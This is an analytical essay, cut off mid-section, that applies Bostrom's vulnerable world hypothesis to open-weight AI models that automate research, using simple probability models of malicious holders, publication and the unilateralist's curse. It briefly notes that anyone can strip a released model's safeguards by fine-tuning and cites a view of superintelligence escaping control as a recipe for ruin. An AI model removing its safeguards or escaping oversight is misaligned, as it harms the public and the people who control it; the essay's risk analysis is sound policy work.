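# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the open release of AI models that automate research

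## The hypothesis and the models it is applied to

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping destructive acts and at cooperating with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in the journal *Global Policy*. He wrote mostly about nuclear and biological weapons. He mentioned AI as a danger only briefly, in a list of technologies that might tempt states to strike first and in a few endnotes, one of them about a race to build superintelligence.

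Since then, developers have built AI systems that do much of a research project with little human help, and some developers publish models that anyone may download. Together these raise a question that Bostrom did not address. If anyone can run cheap automated research, will some holder of such a model (a person or group that can run it on research of its own choosing) find an easy means of mass destruction? If the chance is high enough, should developers or governments restrict the release of these models? The answers depend heavily on exactly what Bostrom claimed, which is more modest than the name of the hypothesis suggests.

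### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, arranged in a particular way, had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, and Szilard had been the first to realize it.

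He would try secrecy, as the real Szilard did, but he would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wanted to contain. Meanwhile, physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work out the trick.

So the hypothetical Szilard might go to the government, as the real Szilard did with Einstein's help, and ask for a ban on nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government could not explain the ban publicly. It would have to close university departments, and the dismissed staff and students would wonder what the secret was. Some would guess it, and some of those would tell colleagues to impress them. Someone who thought the ban was wrong would publish the secret. Even if it were kept in the United States, physicists in other countries would discover it independently.

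The remaining option is to control the materials. A government could forbid glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes and batteries, but shards of glass would litter the landscape for decades, people would hide batteries before the police came, and a civilization can hardly give up metal. Bostrom supposes that there would be political will for such measures only after several cities had been destroyed. Even in this version, which he calls optimistic, enforcement would require informants, constant raids on homes and savage punishment for possession.

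No arrangement of glass and metal explodes in this way, but the story has force because nobody in 1933 could have known that. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) illustrates the luck with a small calculation. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity costs about $50,000 at a wholesale price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, so energy was not the expensive part. The obstacle to a home-made bomb is the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, a fact of physics and industry that, for all anyone knew beforehand, could have been different.

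### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes from the story by picturing humanity drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign that people have been careful about what they draw. Nobody can put a ball back, either. As he writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He amends the picture later in the article, but this simple version already contains his main worry. He counts scientific ideas and procedures as technology, as well as machines, so a black ball could be a few pages of instructions.

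The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development goes on, then "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" under which civilization's devastation becomes "extremely likely", and the way out is for civilization to leave, to a sufficient degree, what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means by this a world with three features, all of them present today:

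- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited too. No dependable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, least of all where states believe their vital security is at stake.
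- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act to a large extent out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom names the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Both are far outside modern experience. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent at most in the Great Depression. The threshold is still well short of extinction. Bostrom wanted it to cover harms large enough that somebody who distrusts state surveillance or values national sovereignty might still accept a good deal of surveillance or some loss of sovereignty to prevent them.

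Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the dangerous technology and can end when an affordable defence arrives. Institutions can contain the danger in the meantime.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks it hopeless to stop research in general but sometimes sensible to forgo a particularly dangerous line of it, and he warns against assuming that complete scientific openness is always best. In his view, protection against every kind of black ball would require both much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. In his most extreme illustration of such policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. The possibility of a black ball gives what philosophers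 call a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons, such as the danger of tyranny, may outweigh. Bostrom says explicitly that he has not done that weighing, so the article does not prove that surveillance, or a ban on some technology, is justified.

Nielsen points out that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and all the defences that will exist alongside them. He also gives a reason not to rely on everyday experience. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released, so one chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark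 might set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example shows how a civilization could be one discovery away from ruin without suspecting it. Unlike the "easy nukes" example, it does not require changing the laws of physics.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's claim with a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable part of the world's resources, and he believes that bioengineering has since brought world-changing destruction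 within reach of smaller and poorer actors. Nielsen's question is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a release can change how vulnerable the world is even if no one knows what other technologies remain to be discovered. He thinks it very likely that superhuman AI would find recipes for catastrophe, but concedes that other informed people have quite different intuitions, which depend heavily on the field they were trained in.

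### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom groups the ways a technology could devastate civilization into four types, only one of which involves people who want the devastation.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden flaw, and well-meaning, well-coordinated people go ahead with it and destroy civilization by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange" matter.

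A Type-2a vulnerability gives a few powerful actors, usually states, the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. The Cold War would have been an example if technology had let the superpower that struck first escape almost unharmed.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain a little by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.

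Open release bears most directly on Type-1, the "easy nukes" case, because a download can give many people a capability at once. In this case a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, with current policing and governance, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be. If anyone could make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly qualify, even though no single bomb would devastate civilization. Among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city out of hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, and they would not need to know of one another.

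Bostrom also considers a bomb that is harder to make, where five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotonnes. He thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability, because although terrorism would get much worse, the great majority of cities could well survive. The case does qualify if the same five people and year of work instead produce a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single point, which he calls "moderately easy bio-doom". One success anywhere would be enough, and he expects that under present conditions some group would manage it within a few years. Groups with the motive have existed. Both Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin gas in the 1990s, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

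A research tool can be dangerous without making mass destruction as easy as a kitchen experiment. If an agent is destructive enough, the tool only has to bring the work within reach of a small, patient team.

### Open weights and automated research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, defines a model's weights as the mathematical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. Training a model consists largely of setting these parameters. A developer can keep the weights private and let customers send requests to its own servers, where it can filter answers, look for abuse and close accounts, or it can publish the weights as a file for others to download.

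*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, so recipients can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.

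Releasing a model openly changes three things. First, the developer can no longer withdraw it, whereas keeping it closed would have left the option of releasing it later. Second, the developer cannot tell who is using it or for what. Third, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Only one person needs to do this, because the altered copy can then circulate like the original. The first change resembles Bostrom's point about the urn, because a mistaken release is permanent in much the same way as a mistaken invention. However, a model that helps with research is at most a means of drawing balls, and most of the balls drawn with it will be white.

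Not everyone who downloads a model can use it, so it makes sense to count the actors who can rather than the downloads. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and they expect the risk of these models being misused to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

Open release has real benefits, and restricting it would forfeit some of them. Outside researchers can examine the inner workings of an open model, which they cannot do when they reach a model through a company's server. Organizations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of languages that the large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Network defenders can run a model without waiting on a provider. Openness also spreads power over the technology beyond a handful of firms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety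 Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might do harm if kept closed, by hindering open science or concentrating a great deal of power. It also says that advanced open models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so what closed models can do in research today is a fair guide to what open ones will soon do.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe an "AI scientist" as an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out an entire study with minimal human supervision. An early example is The AI Scientist, which researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built for machine learning research. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it uses language models to think of an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiments,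 plot the results and write a paper with a literature review, and an automated reviewer then judges the paper. The quality of its work is uneven. A human team independently had nearly the same idea as one of the system's proposals and published it in a physics journal, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper on the system, acknowledges that the humans carried out the idea better.

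Kosmos is a system for analysing data in the natural sciences. A user supplies a dataset and an open-ended goal, and the system works for up to 12 hours, alternating between analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. *Kosmos* (2025) reports that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, and it highlights seven discoveries in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Kosmos and The AI Scientist both consist of software that directs language models through many steps. Anyone who wants to automate research this way therefore needs such software as well as a capable enough model, and the code for The AI Scientist has been released in a public repository.

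Both also work on a computer. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it physically stays high. Software can already predict millions of new crystal structures, for example, but somebody still has to synthesize a material to test the prediction. They expect quick progress where a computer can check the answer and slower progress elsewhere.

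### Three uses of a research-automating model

A malicious or careless holder could put such a model to three rather different uses.

**Finding something new.** The model helps someone draw a black ball that nobody has drawn before, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that an AI that speeds up science would act as a "supercharger" for finding these recipes, perhaps quickly turning up some that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover or never discovered. His earlier notes contain an answer to the objection that chance would already have hit on any simple route to catastrophe. Chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas people who understand a subject can direct their search. Dangerous weapons have generally come from directed search, and automated research increases the amount of it.

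Nielsen also doubts that anyone can separate safe understanding from dangerous understanding, since quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. The paper on The AI Scientist also raises the possibility that such a system might inadvertently make a dangerous substance if it were told to look for new biological materials and connected to an automated laboratory. But Nielsen's argument assumes artificial superintelligence, a system better than people at virtually every cognitive task and able to act in the physical world. He says explicitly that he does not mean present chatbots. Applying his argument to a model that automates much of ordinary research requires assuming that this weaker kind of help speeds up the search for dangerous technologies enough to matter.

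**Making a known danger easier.** In this case the technology has already been drawn from the urn, and AI lets more people use it. Work on engineered viruses or nuclear weapons now takes considerable expertise and resources, and Nielsen expects advanced AI to reduce both greatly. By the mid-1990s Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them with scientific training. By one historian's account it had enough sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. A group with the same intentions and better technical advice might have come closer to its aim. Bostrom allows that a new black-ball technology may at first, perhaps for several years, be too difficult to use outside a few specialized laboratories, and he counts on that period for preparing countermeasures. A model that can solve practical research problems would presumably shorten it.

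These two uses call for different evidence. Evaluators can study the second use by choosing a known hazard and comparing how far people get with and without a model. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophic technology that has not been discovered, so judgements about the first use rest on analogy with past discoveries and on how well the models do in harmless research.

Lermen (2026) traces the idea of AI that builds better AI to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design better ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached that stage, with people still setting the priorities.

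The vulnerable world hypothesis mainly concerns the first two uses, because they could give a small group a means of mass destruction. In Bostrom's scheme, a race to build superintelligence is a Type-2a problem, which arises from the incentives of a few powerful developers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen instead treats a superintelligence that escapes control as a kind of recipe for ruin, and so as a special case of the vulnerable world. Even if loss of control is excluded, the third use matters indirectly, because someone who could improve a downloaded model would have a stronger tool for discovery and for making known dangers easier to bring about than the one the developer tested before release.

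## Writing the argument as steps with numbers

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general. To get from there to restricting the release of research-automating models, a person has to accept seven claims:

1. Some black balls are within reach of the research that people and machines could do in the coming years.
2. Cheap automated research raises the rate at which people draw balls from the urn.
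3. Sooner or later a holder of a released model draws a black one.
4. The technology is easy enough to use that a person or small group could devastate civilization with it.
5. Someone does use it, before a defence exists.
6. Open release adds materially to the chance of all this, compared with keeping the same models closed.
7. Restricting release would prevent much of the added risk at an acceptable cost.

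Someone could agree that automated research will probably end in catastrophe and still see no reason to restrict open models, because they expect closed models to lead to the same dangerous discovery.

The probability that all the claims are true can be found by multiplying the probabilities of each claim, provided that each one assumes the earlier claims are true. Seven claims at 70 per cent each give about 8 per cent, and at 90 per cent each they give about 48 per cent. If the probabilities don't take the earlier claims into account, the answer can easily be too low. For example, a holder is much more likely to find a black ball if black balls are plentiful. Several of the claims are also matters of degree, so it is more informative to estimate how often the bad event would happen and how that changes with the number of holders.

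### Who has argued this way

*Should AI Be Open?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), responds to the founding of OpenAI, whose co-chairs Elon Musk and Sam Altman then intended to make its work freely available. Alexander imagines that the elites of the 1920s fear one country will corner the world's uranium and use atomic bombs to rule, so they pay physicists to find a bomb that needs no uranium. The physicists find one that anybody can build from parts of a Model T engine, but a slight mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

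In this story, careless people destroy the world, and none of them needs to be malicious. Alexander's example is "Dr. Amoral", a developer who skips safety testing to finish first. If everyone can use the latest AI research, he argues, "the most careless person in the world" sets the pace of development. He says this argument assumes that AI will go from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and that it will be hard to control. He accepts that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has the advantage of stopping anyone from exploiting sole possession of the technology. His essay therefore supports the claim that openness adds to the risk, but in a case where the AI itself is the black ball.

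In an interview that Alexander quotes, Altman gave the standard reply to worries about villains, which is that most people are good and, if many people have AIs, they would stop the occasional bad actor. In effect, he denies that someone will use the technology before a defence exists. That hope is reasonable where defending is about as easy as attacking, but in a Type-1 vulnerability the existing defences fail by definition.

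Nielsen has made the most sustained case for the claims about discovery. In his 2025 talk he also considers the objection that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so tracking the few who do should be enough. He replies that many people want power over others, and that competition for it would push them towards dangerous capabilities. This seems to apply more to states and rival groups than to lone individuals, since a person who wants to dominate the world has little use for a weapon that ruins it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen adds that a superintelligence might uncover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while defences often need a coordinated response from the whole of society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act. He describes his graphs illustrating this as aids to intuition, not rigorous models.

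In the postscript to the 2025 talk, Nielsen says that work that builds defences and governance across society is nearly always better than work that makes AI companies more central and powerful. He does not conclude that a few companies should keep the models to themselves, so a reader persuaded by him about dangerous discoveries would still need a separate argument for restricting open release.

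### A malicious holder who discovers and uses

In the simplest route to disaster, the same holder finds the black ball and uses it. The expected number of successes per year is then

N × q × s

where N is the number of holders, q is the share of them who want to devastate civilization, and s is the chance that one such holder finds a means and succeeds with it in a given year. Over T years, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−NqsT), provided that the holders act independently.

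Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, so this example sets q at one in a million, although holders may differ from people in general. There is no comparable starting point for s, so the example uses a round 1 per cent. With a million holders, one is malicious on average, the yearly rate is 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 9.5 per cent. With ten thousand holders, that chance is about 0.1 per cent.

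The table gives the ten-year chance for other values, keeping q at one in a million.

| Holders | s = 0.1% a year | s = 1% a year | s = 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the estimate depends only on the product of the three inputs. A tenfold error about the holders' motives changes the estimate as much as a tenfold error about their number or their chance of success. If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be a thousand times too high or too low, and the 9.5 per cent could be 0.01 per cent or a near certainty. The figures in this table are therefore too uncertain to quote as forecasts.

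Even the low figures can justify considerable expense on a restriction, if it removes the risk. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of people, now about 1.2 billion. A 0.1 per cent chance of that means an expected 1.2 million deaths.

The formula can also describe Alexander's Dr. Amoral, if q is the share of holders who are careless rather than malicious. That share must be far larger than one in a million. But s would then be the chance that a careless holder devastates civilization by mistake, and such a mistake requires a technology as unstable as the Model T bomb.

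*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a model of the same form to estimate how long a civilization lasts once biotechnology has given thousands or millions of people the power to end it. Sotos was estimating one term of Drake's equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that might be sending signals. If E people or groups have the means, and each has a probability P of ending civilization in any year, then civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). Its median remaining life is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

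Replacing E with N and P with q × s gives the calculation for malicious holders. Civilization's median survival time is then about 69 years with a million holders and about 6,900 years with ten thousand. But Sotos counts only those who already have the means of destruction, so his model leaves out discovery. Applying it to a released AI model by counting all million holders as armed, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, would give a median of about eight months. The difference from 69 years comes entirely from dropping s, the chance of finding a means of destruction and making it work.

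The formula assumes a fixed number of people with the means, but that number could grow as hardware gets cheaper and models become easier to run. If it started at ten thousand and doubled every two years, with q and s unchanged, the ten-year chance would be about 0.9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

### A harmless holder who publishes

Suppose a holder who doesn't want to hurt anyone draws the black ball and publishes it, either because they don't recognize the danger or because they believe people ought to know. Anyone who can follow the instructions could then use it.

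The share of malicious holders has no effect on how soon this discovery comes, because harmless researchers make almost all the draws. The wait depends on how many of the balls are black and on the total number of draws in the world, including those made with closed models or no model at all. If open holders make 20 per cent of all draws and a ban stops them completely, drawing continues at 80 per cent of its former rate, and the expected wait becomes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as long. An expected wait of 20 years would become 25, and the chance of the discovery coming within ten years would fall from about 39 per cent to 33. If some of the former holders carried on with closed models, the ban would delay the discovery by less.

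Five extra years could be valuable if people used them to build a defence, but otherwise they only postpone the problem. Restricting release therefore looks much more effective against malicious discoverers than against harmless ones who publish. For malicious discoverers, a hundredfold cut in the number of people who have the model cuts the risk about a hundredfold.

After a discovery is published, the number of people who would use it depends on how many can carry out the instructions, with or without a model, and what fraction of them want to. If one person in a million were willing and all eight billion people were able, there would be 8,000 users. If only ten thousand specialists were able, the expected number would be 0.01, and quite possibly nobody would ever use the discovery. So the danger from publication depends mainly on how hard the technology is to use. A model that helps people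 follow the instructions would increase the number who can, so restricting it could still help after publication.

With a million holders and the values of q and s used above, malicious holders find and use black balls at a rate of 1 per cent a year. Harmless holders would publish black balls at the same rate if each had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of finding and publishing one, so publication is the bigger worry if the chance is higher than roughly that. A malicious holder searches deliberately and may be thousands of times more likely than a harmless one to find a black ball, but he would have to be about a million times more likely to outweigh all the harmless holders. That figure doesn't allow for the possibility that nobody uses what they publish.

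### The unilateralist's curse

Anyone who knows about a dangerous discovery can make it public, even if everyone else who knows stays silent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when everyone means well. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

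In their model, N agents each consider an action whose true value to the world is V*. None of them knows V*. Each makes an estimate that equals V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead with a harmful action is

1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose that V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then makes the wrong choice about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty. Although no agent is biased or selfish, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, much as Alexander's most careless developer sets the pace.

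Bostrom and colleagues also give the real example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it works, and each kept the secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The curse can affect open models twice. Developers face it first, when several have comparable models and each decides whether to publish the weights. If ten developers could make the same harmful release and one resolves never to do it, the chance that somebody does falls only from 82 to 79 per cent. One company's restraint achieves little unless the others are also bound. Holders face it later, if several independently find the same dangerous result and each decides whether to publish it. As the number of capable holders grows, more people have to make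 the right choice.

These percentages are correct only if developers make errors independently, but developers who read the same safety evaluations will tend to be right or wrong together. At least one developer making a mistaken release is therefore less likely than the formula implies.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The agents can pool their evidence before anyone acts, though if the discovery is dangerous, this may itself spread the information. Developers deciding whether to release a model have less of this problem, because they can compare test results while the weights are still private. An agent can also estimate what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1, instead of whenever it is positive. The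 agents can also defer to a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to this until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, and good actions get blocked. A licensing system that gave each of several regulators a veto over model releases would have this problem.

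*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who acted alone have often done enormous good, citing Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis among others. Its author thinks that society already punishes dissent enough. Where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the author holds that the harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour people who acted alone, although successes may be more memorable than failures. The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity but weaker against caution about a single irreversible act. The *Progressive* case also shows that well-meaning people do sometimes publish weapons secrets.

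One reader commented on the post that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good. This is a limitation when the agents are AI developers, who may gain customers or prestige from a release. Such incentives would make a harmful release more likely than honest error alone would, while fear of lawsuits would make one less likely.

### When nobody knows how many holders it takes

The calculation for malicious holders made risk roughly proportional to their number, but risk may be much less sensitive to that number. In his original article, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

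Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number could be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, each about equally plausible. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain over several orders of magnitude, and Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between half the present residual and all of it. This interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one order of magnitude. Halving therefore removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and about 5 per cent if it spans six.

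Bostrom does not apply this arithmetic to people who hold AI models, but it works for them too. Suppose a million holders would be enough for one of them to find and use a black ball, and the smallest sufficient number is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from a hundred to a million. Halving the number of holders would then cut the risk by about 7.5 per cent. Cutting the number to one thousand would remove about 75 per cent of the risk, leaving the cases in which fewer than a thousand holders are enough.

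The result depends on where the range lies. If the sufficient number could be anything from ten thousand to a hundred million, a million holders would have only a 50 per cent chance of being enough. Halving the number of holders would then remove 15 per cent of the risk, and cutting it to ten thousand would remove all of the risk. No evidence establishes either range, so the percentages are only illustrative.

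The two calculations disagree because they treat s differently. If s is known and small, each holder adds about the same amount of risk. If s could be almost anything, much of the danger comes from worlds where a black ball is so easy to find that even a few holders would be too many. In the second case, a mild restriction, such as a registration form that discourages half of all users, would accomplish very little, because a restriction would have to cut the number of holders by a factor of hundreds or thousands to make much difference.

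Bostrom sees more promise in screening applicants to specialized laboratories during the first few years, while a new technology is still confined to them. Screening may also be more promising for models that only a few organizations can afford to run.

### Counting holders

A popular model's public download count can overstate or understate N, the number of holders. It can be too high because one organization may download the same file many times, and many people who download a large model never manage to use it for anything demanding. If one download in a hundred produced a holder, a million downloads would mean ten thousand holders, and the ten-year chance in the example would be 0.1 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. The count can be too low because people pass copies on privately, and a company may download a model once and then let thousands of customers run it.

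A subtler mistake is to treat holders as independent, as both the formula above and Sotos's model do. If ten malicious holders each have an average 1 per cent chance of success per year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 63 per cent. But the 1 per cent might instead reflect uncertainty about whether the urn contains an easy black ball. There might be a 10 per cent chance that it does, in which case each holder would have a 10 per cent chance per year of finding and using it, and no chance otherwise. Each holder's average chance is still 1 per cent per year, but the probability that at least one succeeds within ten years is now about 10 per cent, and would remain so with a thousand malicious holders.

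People who use the same model are also limited by the same weaknesses. If the model cannot solve a necessary step, a million people running it may all get stuck there, and their work amounts to far fewer than a million separate searches. A trick that gets one of them past that step could work for all the others once it circulates.

After a first attack, assuming that attacks are independent understates the risk of more. Bostrom notes that people are more likely to commit a destructive act once it is a familiar possibility, and the first home-made nuclear weapon would make bombing a city a familiar possibility everywhere. The first success may therefore be less likely than the simple formula implies, and the second and third much more likely. This matters most for weapons like the easy nuclear bomb, where civilization's survival depends on how many people copy the first attack.

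## Testing whether invention resembles drawing from an urn

People have been inventing things for many thousands of years, and no invention has yet devastated the civilization that made it. This record is evidence that black balls are rare or absent, but if we use the urn model to quantify that evidence, the results are much less reassuring than the length of the record suggests.

### What a run of safe draws shows

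Suppose that a fixed share of the balls is black, that nobody knows the share, and that each draw is a random pick. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, starts from a uniform prior. This means that before the first draw, every share from zero to 100 per cent is equally likely. Each safe draw then makes the larger shares less believable. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m draws include at least one black ball is

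m ÷ (n + m + 1).

After a thousand safe draws, the next ball has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being black, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand draws is about 50 per cent. That chance is about the same whenever a large number of safe draws is followed by an equal number of new ones. So a long safe record is good evidence that the next invention will be safe, but poor evidence that as many inventions again will all be safe. Cheap automated research might produce that many fairly quickly.

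The 50 per cent depends on the prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to shares close to zero or to 100 per cent. With it, the chance of a black ball in the next n draws, after n safe draws, is about 29 per cent (1 − 1/√2). A third prior gives an even chance that the urn has no black balls and otherwise treats every share as equally likely. With that prior, after a thousand safe draws, the chance of a black ball in the next thousand is about 0.05 per cent. Nobody can tell from the record which prior is right. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that statistics cannot decide the hypothesis until somebody draws a black ball or empties the urn.

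Agreeing on a prior would not help much, because there is no standard for what counts as one draw. The transistor could be one invention or several hundred. The choice doesn't change the 50 per cent chance of a black ball in the next n draws, but it changes how soon those draws will happen. If people had invented at a constant rate for 10,000 years, the next ten years would add 0.1 per cent to the total, and the uniform prior would give a 0.1 per cent chance of a black ball in that time. If the total has instead been growing by 4 per cent a year, a figure one might get by counting patents or scientific papers, the next ten years will add 48 per cent to it, and the chance is about 32 per cent.

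The draws also differ from one another. Most past inventions, such as pottery and the plough, could not have killed a large part of humanity under any circumstances, so their safety is little evidence that synthetic biology is safe. It also isn't clear that every past draw was safe. Bostrom points out that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though he doesn't count them because those peoples were not the inventors. Nuclear weapons are also a doubtful case. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars who think the probability of such a war was always low. If the estimate is right, the record of safe draws depends a good deal on luck in the years after nuclear weapons were invented.

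Finally, the record of past draws is subject to survivorship bias. If a thousand civilizations drew from equally dangerous urns and most died out, each survivor would look back on an unbroken run of safe draws. This problem is severe for extinction but milder for devastation as Bostrom defines it, because if an invention had killed 15 per cent of humanity, the other 85 per cent would have been around to record it. The absence of any such event is therefore real evidence, but for the other reasons nobody can turn it into a trustworthy probability.

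### Textures, strings, a tube and many hands

Bostrom does not defend the simple urn as realistic. He recommends trying to develop safer technologies first, which would make no sense if the colour of every ball came as a complete surprise. He therefore suggests four changes to the model, each of which alters what we should expect from automated research.

The balls might have different textures that correlate with their colour, giving people a clue before they draw one. Bostrom thinks some textures are obvious. For example, cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers would plainly make it easier to build bombs. To see how much a clue could matter, suppose that one ball in a million is black and that all the black balls are in a rough-textured part that makes up 0.1 per cent of the urn. A thousand random draws from the whole urn would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a black ball, compared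 with 63 per cent for a thousand draws from the rough part.

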